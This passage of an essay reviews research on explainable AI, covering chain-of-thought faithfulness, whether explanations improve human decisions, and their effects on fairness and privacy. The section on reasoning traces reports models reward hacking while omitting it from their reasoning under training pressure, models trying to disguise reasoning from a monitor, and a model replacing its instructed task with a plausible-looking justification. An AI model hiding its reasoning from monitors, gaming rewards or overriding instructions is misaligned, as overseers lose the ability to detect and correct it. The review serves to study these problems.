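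Planted hints are unusual, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary use instead. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, giving a different argument each time. Something other than the arguments must have produced at least one of those answers. Models that reason at length before answering did better on this test but were still not entirely faithful.

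Other tests treat the written reasons as a prediction. *Position* (2026) describes altering the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is two missed payments, the lender can delete them and ask again. This is a fair test of any explanation, and people could have applied it to MYCIN.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning text, or make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step, to see whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that these two approaches are related but asymmetric, so a model trained to do well on one may not improve as much on the other. As with deletion tests, whether an explanation appears to match what the model does depends partly on the measure used.

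### Reasons without a trace

MYCIN's traces were faithful by construction but lacked justification. Language models, by contrast, easily produce justifications, but it is difficult to find out whether the stated reasons influenced the answer.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to a source text, as instructed, when it conflicted with their training. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet produced reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. On sensitive social topics, the figure was 96.7%. When GPT-4o failed, it most often departed from the source after reasoning only about the document's structure. DeepSeek-V3 mostly followed the source as instructed.

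GPT-4o's reasoning was useless for finding out what had happened. Claude's revealed the decision and gave a reason for it, which MYCIN could not do. However, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* warns that someone reading it without the original instructions would see a responsible-looking argument and might not realise that the model had replaced its task with another.

### What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning

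A trace can also become less faithful during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety and security for one of its language models, and a longer Google document on the same model includes figures on this loss of faithfulness.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the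 number of hacks rose in line with the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46.

Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the reasoning, so that training no longer put direct pressure on the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed about the same in that run, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the drop. This is one small run and one comparison, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. One would expect a drop, though, because if writing about a hack lowers the model's reward, training should make the model write about hacks less.

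MYCIN's traces could not drift away from its behaviour like this, because the program built them from its rules.

### When an incomplete trace is still useful

The standard reply is that a trace can be informative without being complete. Young distinguishes reasoning that perfectly mirrors a model's internal calculation from reasoning that merely accompanies the behaviour people want to detect.

This seems right, but the evidence covers only some kinds of task. The best support comes from problems too hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports on a Google DeepMind experiment in which Gemini models had to solve a difficult science question while disguising their reasoning as work on another subject. The models struggled to do this without a second model, which was checking for it, noticing. When a model needs the text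 to reach the answer, it can't easily leave out the important parts.

There is also good evidence from programming. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, monitoring the stronger o3-mini, caught reward hacking far more effectively when it could read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. OpenAI had not trained o3-mini against the monitor, and the Google run suggests that this matters.

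The evidence is much weaker for easy decisions, probably including ordinary loan applications, where a model can reach its answer without writing out its reasoning. If the reasoning behind a refusal mentions the applicant's nationality, that is worth investigating, but leaving it out is only weak evidence that it played no part, because the experiments with hints show that models often omit something that changed the answer. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so what an omission indicates can vary even within the same model.

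Future models may also do less of their reasoning in text. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual written sequence of steps. The best argument for trusting the text is that models need it to solve hard problems, and that argument weakens as they can do more of the work without it.

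## Whether explanations help people predict and rely on a learned model

The builders of expert systems wanted users to understand, predict and trust a system, and to know when to overrule it. Even an accurate explanation may not achieve this, because people may ignore it, misread it or find it too convincing. Lim, Dey and Avrahami found that explaining why a small decision tree produced an output helped people understand the tree. Later experiments tested whether people also make better decisions when they can read a learned model or get explanations of its output.

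### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which works like the lender's scoring formula. For some the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight features. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. All the models predicted the same prices for ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

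In the main version, participants first guessed what the model would predict (*g*), then saw its prediction (*m*), then estimated the price themselves (*e*). The gap |*m* − *g*| measures how well they could predict the model, and the gap |*m* − *e*| measures how closely they followed it.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting it, while those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) similarly found, with 1,000 participants, that the more operations a readable model needed, the worse people were at working out its output or predicting how a change to the input would affect it. The old goal of prediction therefore seems achievable only for very simple learned models.

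Being able to predict the model didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people followed the transparent two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, and they would have done better by always accepting the model's predicted price.

The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people with a black box. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

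The harm disappeared in a version where participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. It returned in the final experiment, but not for participants who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself, and the effect of the warning supports this.

Rudin expects readable models to make mistakes easier to find, and in one respect these experiments support her view. The researchers read the model's weights, saw that extra bathrooms counted for too much, and used that flaw to design the odd apartment. Someone with time to study a model can find a flaw that a person pricing one apartment after another will miss. A lender might therefore get more from showing its formula to an auditor than from showing it to every loan officer.

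### Trust and appropriate reliance

In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed both models equally closely. A survey about trust would have measured a difference that had no effect on what people did.

Trust can also accompany worse decisions. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports that people with more positive attitudes toward AI made worse judgments when they had AI guidance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

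*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review covering 20 papers on explainability, found that explanations increased trust in some studies but not in others, and sometimes added mental effort or slowed people down.

Researchers therefore also look at what people do with right and wrong advice:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
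| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Vasconcelos and colleagues measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept. This has to be measured separately from overall accuracy, because over-reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a loan officer receives 100 recommendations to accept or refuse, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she follows 72 of the right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. With explanations, she finds the model more convincing and follows 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so she makes 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions. Her accuracy is the same, but her over-reliance has gone from 40% to 60%, and she is less likely to correct the model's decision when it misjudges an applicant.

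### Whether explanations make people accept wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found much the same pattern in two of three tasks. They were suspicious of earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, because the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI about 75%. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing, and using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

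Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

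On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant further improvement. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence score and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong.

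Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people were about 5% more accurate with explanations than with the AI's confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on this task obvious, so they learned to be wary of it.

When a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, more participants rated the explanations useful (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The team also tried showing evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

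### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with AI advice without explanations. On the beer reviews, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than half a point.

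Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those with poorly documented randomisation, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for explanations of which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for advice on what would change the outcome.

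Most of the variation came from five of the 68 comparisons, and removing them left the average almost unchanged, so the small average doesn't seem to be mainly the result of large benefits in some studies offsetting large harms in others. However, the analysis covers only accuracy on classification tasks. It excludes experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, where the apartment studies found their clearest benefit.

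### Explanations that language models write

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these justifications affect people. Each of their 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right exactly half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

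The first two columns of figures below show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The third shows their overall accuracy in the experiment, and the last is a projection of that accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy, Theta right 50% | Accuracy, Theta right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
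| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The best design depends on how accurate the model is. Sources alone work best when the model is right half the time, but adding an explanation helps when it is much more accurate, because there are far more right answers to follow, although people who get a wrong answer are more likely to believe it.

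Participants often followed wrong answers more readily than right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some chatbots' links. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations had this problem, so the figures could easily differ with other questions.

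### Doctors

Expertise does not protect people from bad advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases alone and then again with AI support. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the AI's advice was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong. These figures measure the effect of AI advice in general, not of explanations.

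Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did vary the explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, and their results look much more encouraging. They asked 101 US radiologists to each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

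Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors recognise and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures give only partial support to that conclusion. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% for the first item on its list, so some radiologists simply had better advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice this often:

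| Format | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| List of five (first item) | 80.0% |

The reasoning was much safer than the list, but it did not reduce over-reliance compared with a plain answer. Two further checks gave conflicting results on whether the reasoning had any benefit of its own. Its advantage remained when the researchers controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they kept only cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, although this also removed many cases where advice could make a difference. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists. Bansal and colleagues warned about such settings, where more agreement with the AI tends to raise accuracy.

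### The argument from cheap checking

Some researchers reply that explanations do help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow this easily. On this view, the results were disappointing because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the original task.

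A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two. By contrast, readers can't confirm a forecast of next year's house prices today, however much reasoning comes with it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. In their first study, 340 people had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the path.

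If the argument is right, the highlighted path should make little difference in a small maze, which people can quickly solve themselves, and a big difference in a large one. As predicted, the path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) and made no difference in the 10-by-10 mazes. The researchers had also expected a benefit in 25-by-25 mazes but did not find one. In further studies, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check and when people earned more money for correct answers.

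The argument also fits many of the other results. People took about 17 seconds to judge a beer review, so highlighted words could not save them much work. Reading an argument for an answer to a logic question may be as hard as solving it, and only 2% of participants on that task reported using explanations to check the AI. The contradictions in Theta's explanations gave people an unusually easy way to check the AI, and so did the links, for those who clicked them. The argument may also explain why explanations improved performance in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), where 4,302 online participants sorted radiology reports into normal and abnormal. Those participants could perhaps compare an explanation with the report.

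In the apartment experiments, participants who saw the weights could verify the model's arithmetic, which was correct even for the apartment with three bathrooms. But they needed to check the price, and the weights gave them no independent evidence of that. The step-by-step medical reasoning is a harder case for the argument. A radiologist could presumably compare the steps with the scan, yet the group that saw the steps was no less likely to follow wrong advice than the group that saw only a diagnosis.

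The argument can also be used to excuse any explanation that fails, because defenders can always say that checking took too much effort. To avoid this, researchers have to vary the effort of checking before they see the results, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

Making explanations easy to check would solve only part of the lender's problem. If an explanation cites three missed payments, the loan officer can open the file and find that two of them belong to another customer with the same name. But she cannot check whether the applicant would repay the loan, which is what the model predicts.

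Another approach to over-reliance is to push people to consider the evidence themselves, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats such methods as a separate family of remedies. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, these methods reduced reliance on right advice as well as wrong advice.

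### From the laboratory to work with real stakes

People in these experiments had little to lose. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee, while Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correctly judged review, plus bonuses for high accuracy. Since people in the maze studies relied less on wrong advice when more money was at stake, a doctor responsible for a patient might also check more carefully. But a doctor at the end of a long shift may have less time to check than someone solving mazes at home.

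The AI in the experiments was also wrong unusually often, up to half the time. If a real system is wrong once in 200 cases, its users have few chances to learn what its mistakes look like and may reasonably decide that checking every case isn't worth the effort.

Participants who judged reviews were also told after each one whether they were right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. She never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid, so if the model is too harsh on self-employed applicants, she will not discover this from experience.

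Real decisions also involve more information and more options. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which tested physicians on a simplified treatment task, notes that clinicians normally know a patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease, and often choose between more than two actions. The extra information could help them notice bad advice or leave them less attention for the explanation. The physicians in the study also did not know whether the AI had been validated, which a hospital would normally tell its staff.

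Most of the experiments measured only accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. For example, missing a cancer lowers a radiologist's accuracy no more than giving a harmless cyst the wrong name.

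## What explaining a model does for fairness and privacy

Overall accuracy also doesn't show who bears the mistakes. A loan officer who decides 84 of 100 applications correctly may make most of her errors on applications from women. Supporters of explainable AI say that explanations help with this. Baker and Xiang make the strongest version of the claim, arguing that developers have to find a bias before they can correct it and that explanations are well suited to finding it. If SHAP shows that an applicant's gender contributed most to her refusal, the lender has an obvious problem to fix.

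### Where an explanation exposed a bias

Baker and Xiang cite a study of young offenders in which LIME showed that models predicting reoffending relied largely on sex and nationality. The researchers also trained models only on circumstances that can change, such as school performance and social support. The gaps in errors between groups were worse when the models also had fixed facts such as sex and nationality. Those models wrongly labelled men and foreigners as future reoffenders significantly more often than others.

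LIME suggested which inputs to change, and the comparison of errors showed that those inputs were causing harm. The researchers also found that correcting the bias made the model less accurate.

Baker and Xiang describe two other tools that go further. Gopher removes groups of training records and measures fairness again to find which records cause a bias. The second tool is a prototype for loan decisions, in which users mark decisions as fair or unfair and suggest different weights. Using those suggestions made the model fairer by one common measure, though the prototype's developers warned that users could introduce their own biases. Both tools depend on a measure of outcomes to check whether a repair has worked.

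### A model that ignores group membership

Suppose the lender's model has no information about which of two ethnic groups, A and B, an applicant belongs to. It approves 70% of applicants in postcode 1 and 30% in postcode 2. Of group A's applicants, 80% live in postcode 1 and the rest in postcode 2. For group B, the shares are 20% and 80%. The approval rates are then:

- Group A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%
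- Group B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

An explanation of any of these decisions correctly gives group membership no weight, so a more faithful explanation would not reveal the gap. A common test for discrimination, which reruns the model with only the applicant's group changed, would also miss it.

The gap is large by legal standards. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) notes that US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio of approval rates below 80% as evidence of harm to the disadvantaged group. Here the ratio is 38 ÷ 62, or about 61%.

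A local explanation can't show this gap because it covers only one applicant's decision. Two refused applicants in postcode 2, one from group A and one from group B, might receive identical letters saying that their postcode counted against them. The lender can find the gap only by comparing approvals across the two groups, which requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

Whether the gap is unfair depends on further facts that aren't in the explanation. One definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates for both groups, so the lender fails it. Another, equality of opportunity, requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. Consider two possibilities, assuming that the lender approves only people who would repay and that the two groups are equally reliable within each postcode:

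| Would repay, postcode 1 | Would repay, postcode 2 | Reliable people approved, group A | Reliable people approved, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 89% | 54% |

In the first case, everyone who would repay gets a loan, so the lender achieves equality of opportunity. In the second, the lender turns away nearly half of the people in group B who would repay. The model and its explanations could be the same in both cases.

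Conversely, a model can rely heavily on group membership and still produce equal approval rates. If the lender approved 60% of group B's applicants in postcode 2 and kept every other rate the same, both groups would have an approval rate of 62%. An explanation would flag this model as biased because it treats neighbours with the same finances differently. Goyal and colleagues point out that US lenders are not allowed to use protected characteristics such as gender in this way. But anyone who used the weight on group membership to check for demographic parity would wrongly fail this model and pass the earlier one, which approves the two groups at different rates.

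A global explanation would at least show that postcode matters a lot. An auditor who knew where the two groups live could then suspect a problem and count the approvals. The explanation would be a useful lead, but she could also have counted the approvals without it.

Individual explanations help more when an applicant wants to contest her own refusal, for instance because the lender has recorded someone else's missed payments under her name. Pi (2023) reports in *Beyond XAI* that many researchers think people need an explanation before they can contest a decision. Critics reply that this puts the burden on the person the decision has hurt. An applicant from group B would also have little to contest, because every statement in her letter is true.

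### What researchers claim for explanations

Claims that explanations promote fairness are common. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) collects them from 175 articles and sorts them into seven types. The vaguest is that explanation helps with fairness in general. The other six are that it helps people report unfairness, trace its sources, reduce it, judge it for themselves or apply their own idea of fairness, and that it makes people feel more fairly treated.

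Deck and colleagues conclude that many of these claims are too vague, lack a reason for preferring one kind of fairness to another, or rely on the methods to do things they can't. One of their examples is the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which describes explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness". The same survey later takes a much weaker position, treating fairness as a separate principle that good explanations do not settle.

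The claims are more plausible when they concern a model's decision process. If the law forbids a lender to use nationality, an explanation showing that the model gives nationality a large weight is directly relevant, though it is much less relevant to how loans are distributed. Even for the decision process, popular methods such as LIME and SHAP don't account for correlations between features, so they would not show that a model is using postcode as a proxy for ethnic group.

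Acting on an explanation can also make a model less fair. Some methods drop a sensitive feature once LIME shows that the model relies on it. Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting college success from standardised test scores. Wealthier students can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that can't use group membership has to treat the same score alike for everyone, and may follow the pattern that fits the majority.

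Deck and colleagues also warn that explanations can make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* holds that post hoc methods with only black-box access can't reliably certify that a model is fair. Asking applicants whether a decision was fair can't replace measuring fairness, because one experiment in the survey found that people's ratings depended mainly on whether the decision favored them.

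### Whether people notice an unfair model

A person who sees an explanation might still work out that a model is unfair and correct for it. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 350 people recruited online, who judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers assigned each applicant an invented gender and trained models that favoured men. One version of the model used gender directly, while the other used the applicant's college, and some of the colleges were women's colleges.

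Each participant first judged ten applicants. The model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two of the five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The chart came from the model's own weights, so it was faithful to the model.

The researchers then told participants that the model favoured men. They also told some participants in the college version which colleges were associated with women. Everyone judged ten more applicants. In the table, "no change" means no statistically significant change, and "parity" is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men.

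| | Noticed unfairness, gender version | Noticed unfairness, college version | Parity, gender version | Parity, college version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | More | No change | Fell | Fell |
| Then adding the disclosures | No change | More | No change | Rose |
| Adding both, compared with neither | More | More | No change | No change |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart listed "gender", but not when the bias operated through applicants' colleges. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women. Some participants adopted the model's bias against women's colleges, writing that an applicant from one "didn't go to a good college". Telling people about the bias partly reversed this effect, but they were still no fairer than people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures.

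Accuracy rose as parity fell. To imitate biased historical records, the researchers had assigned genders so that women were late with repayments more often. People who followed the model were therefore right more often by the standard of those records. Someone who defines fairness as equal approval rates will consider the fall in parity a harm, while a lender interested only in repayment might not. The participants weren't loan officers, and ten applicants are very few for judging a pattern.

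Goyal and colleagues describe other experiments with mixed results. In one, local explanations helped people spot differences in how a model treated particular cases, while global ones mostly made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to think it fair. In another, explanations that highlighted protected features led people to overrule the model more often, even when this made the results less fair. In a third, explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and they continued to do so after the researchers took the AI away.

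Some participants may hardly look at the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that people in its study would read every explanation in detail, but found that this was wrong.

The most encouraging result comes from explanations that describe the bias itself. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 people to decide whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice plus a chart of how biased the AI was and against whom. The gap between the shares of Black and white candidates each person refused was smallest, on average, with the chart. Gaps in either direction counted as positive, so they did not cancel out in the average.

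The three conditions had different numbers of cases, however, and that alone could produce the pattern. Imagine a person who decides every case by tossing a coin. With *m* candidates from each group, the gap between the groups would on average be

C(2*m*, *m*) ÷ 2²ᵐ,

where C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. With four candidates from each group, this is 70 ÷ 256, or 27.3%. The gap shrinks as the number of cases grows, just as a long series of coin tosses usually comes closer to half heads than a short one.

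| Condition | Cases per person | Average gap in the study | Average gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4% | 14.0% |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect from the differing numbers of cases. The close match with the coin tosses makes that hard to accept, so the study is weak evidence that the chart reduced anyone's bias. The advice was also artificial, since the researchers made it right as often as wrong and generated the charts from random numbers. Explaining a bias directly is still a sensible idea, and a repeat with equal numbers of cases would test it much better.

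### Why an explanation carries information about training data

Baker and Xiang claim only that explanation helps privacy "in an indirect manner", because models can still be explained while data is protected. Explanations can also harm privacy, because they reveal some of a model's behaviour, which depends on the records it was trained on.

Training tends to make a model confident about the people in its data. In a lending model, for example, a slightly larger loan might hardly change a past borrower's score. An applicant who wasn't in the data is more likely to fall near the boundary between approval and refusal, where small changes matter more. An explanation that measures the effect of small changes will therefore tend to show smaller effects for the past borrower. Someone who has her details could use this to guess whether she was in the training data, which researchers call membership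 inference. Membership could be very sensitive if the data came from an addiction clinic, though it may not matter much for a loan.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used six data sets to test whether a model's explanations reveal which records were in its training data. Half of the tested records were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Explanations based on gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, revealed membership for two of the data sets, one on shopping habits with 600 features per person and one on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. The method did no better than guessing on two ordinary tabular data sets with far fewer features, and it also failed on images.

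Memorisation explains much of the difference. The shopping model was right about every training record but only 75% of new ones. On the two smaller tables, the models did about equally well on old and new records, so they had memorised little that could leak. This evidence suggests that a scoring formula with three inputs, fitted to 50,000 past loans, carries little risk, while a large network trained on thousands of details about each customer carries more.

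Explanations also revealed nothing beyond what the strongest other source, such as the model's full prediction, already revealed. This is less reassuring for a lender that keeps its scores secret and sends applicants only a decision and the reasons for it, because the reasons may then be the main source of leaked information.

Explanations that show similar cases are riskier because they can reveal training records directly. For data with many features, Shokri and colleagues could recover almost the whole training set from these explanations. Unusual records have more influence on a model and appear more often as examples, so minorities were at particular risk. A lender that shows an applicant three similar refusals could therefore harm both privacy and fairness, even if the examples help her understand her case.

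*SoK* (2023), an overview of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, describes attacks that use an explanation to reconstruct the input of the person who received it, even if that person is not in the training data. *SoK* (2026), an overview of privacy attacks through explanations, reports that a readable model trained to imitate a black box can leak more private information than the black box. If the lender published a small decision tree to explain its network, the tree might expose borrowers more than the network did.

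### What protection costs

One defence is to choose explanations that leak less. Shokri and colleagues found that their attack did no better than guessing against SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that methods based on altered copies are comparatively resistant. But the copies may be unlike any real application, which can make the explanations less faithful to the model. The same review reports that better explanations of which features mattered tended to leak more.

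Another defence, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. If *M* is the training procedure, and *D* and *D*′ are two data sets that differ in one person's record, then for every set *S* of possible models

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

With *ε* = 0.1, adding or removing one borrower can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. The guarantee also covers anything computed from the finished model alone, including a gradient explanation, but not an explanation that uses the original records, such as a list of similar cases.

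*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) proposes this kind of training as a defence against attacks that use explanations, and examines whether it can work without making the model less accurate. Results conflict on how the training affects the explanations themselves. Baker and Xiang describe a study in which adding noise to protect the data barely changed SHAP values, although simple linear models were affected more than complex ones. Pi cites research in which differential privacy made explanations harder to interpret, and another study in which it interfered with concept-based explanations of medical images, so that the model needed extra training.

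None of these results measures the loss of fidelity. Noise in training produces a different model, and a faithful explanation has to match that new model. If the SHAP values stay almost the same, the explanation is stable but could still be wrong. To measure the loss, researchers would have to run the same fidelity test on a protected and an unprotected model, for example by predicting the effect of a smaller loan and then checking the prediction.

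### When the principles conflict

All of this evidence is compatible with grouping explainability, fairness and privacy under Responsible AI. That taxonomy requires an organisation to attend to each principle, but the principles may still conflict. The EU expert group expects such conflicts, so its guidelines call for organisations to record and justify each trade-off.

This is a good defence of the taxonomy, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that explainability is the foundation of fairness and privacy, because explainability sometimes weakens them. Petersen and colleagues also doubt that anyone will ever find a universal procedure for making a system safe, private, transparent and fair, so organisations will have to settle many of these conflicts case by case.

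One entry in the lender's record might cover its letters to applicants. Showing applicants similar refusals could expose other customers, so the lender instead tells each applicant what loan it would have approved. The entry names the manager who made this decision and explains what applicants lose by it.

A second entry would have to address the gap between 62% and 38%. To find it, the lender needs to know its applicants' ethnic groups, which a privacy officer would rather not collect. Goyal and colleagues had to invent the genders in their experiment because the real loan records didn't include them. The lender could ask applicants to volunteer the information, store it out of reach of the model and the loan officers, and let one auditor use it to compare approval rates. Some applicants will refuse to answer, which will make the comparison less exact, so the record should include how large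 a gap the auditor could miss.

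## Whether a system can be shown safe without being understood

An auditor can measure the gap in the lender's approval rates without knowing how its model works, and engineers can check the limiter on a chemical tank without understanding the network that runs the heater. There is no similarly direct measurement for a model that reads X-rays or writes software, so whoever approves it has to rely mostly on tests. People disagree about whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the model reaches its answers.

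### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that a system can be shown safe without being understood, because medicine already works this way. Doctors trust aspirin and lithium because patients who take them get better. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers are still unsure why.

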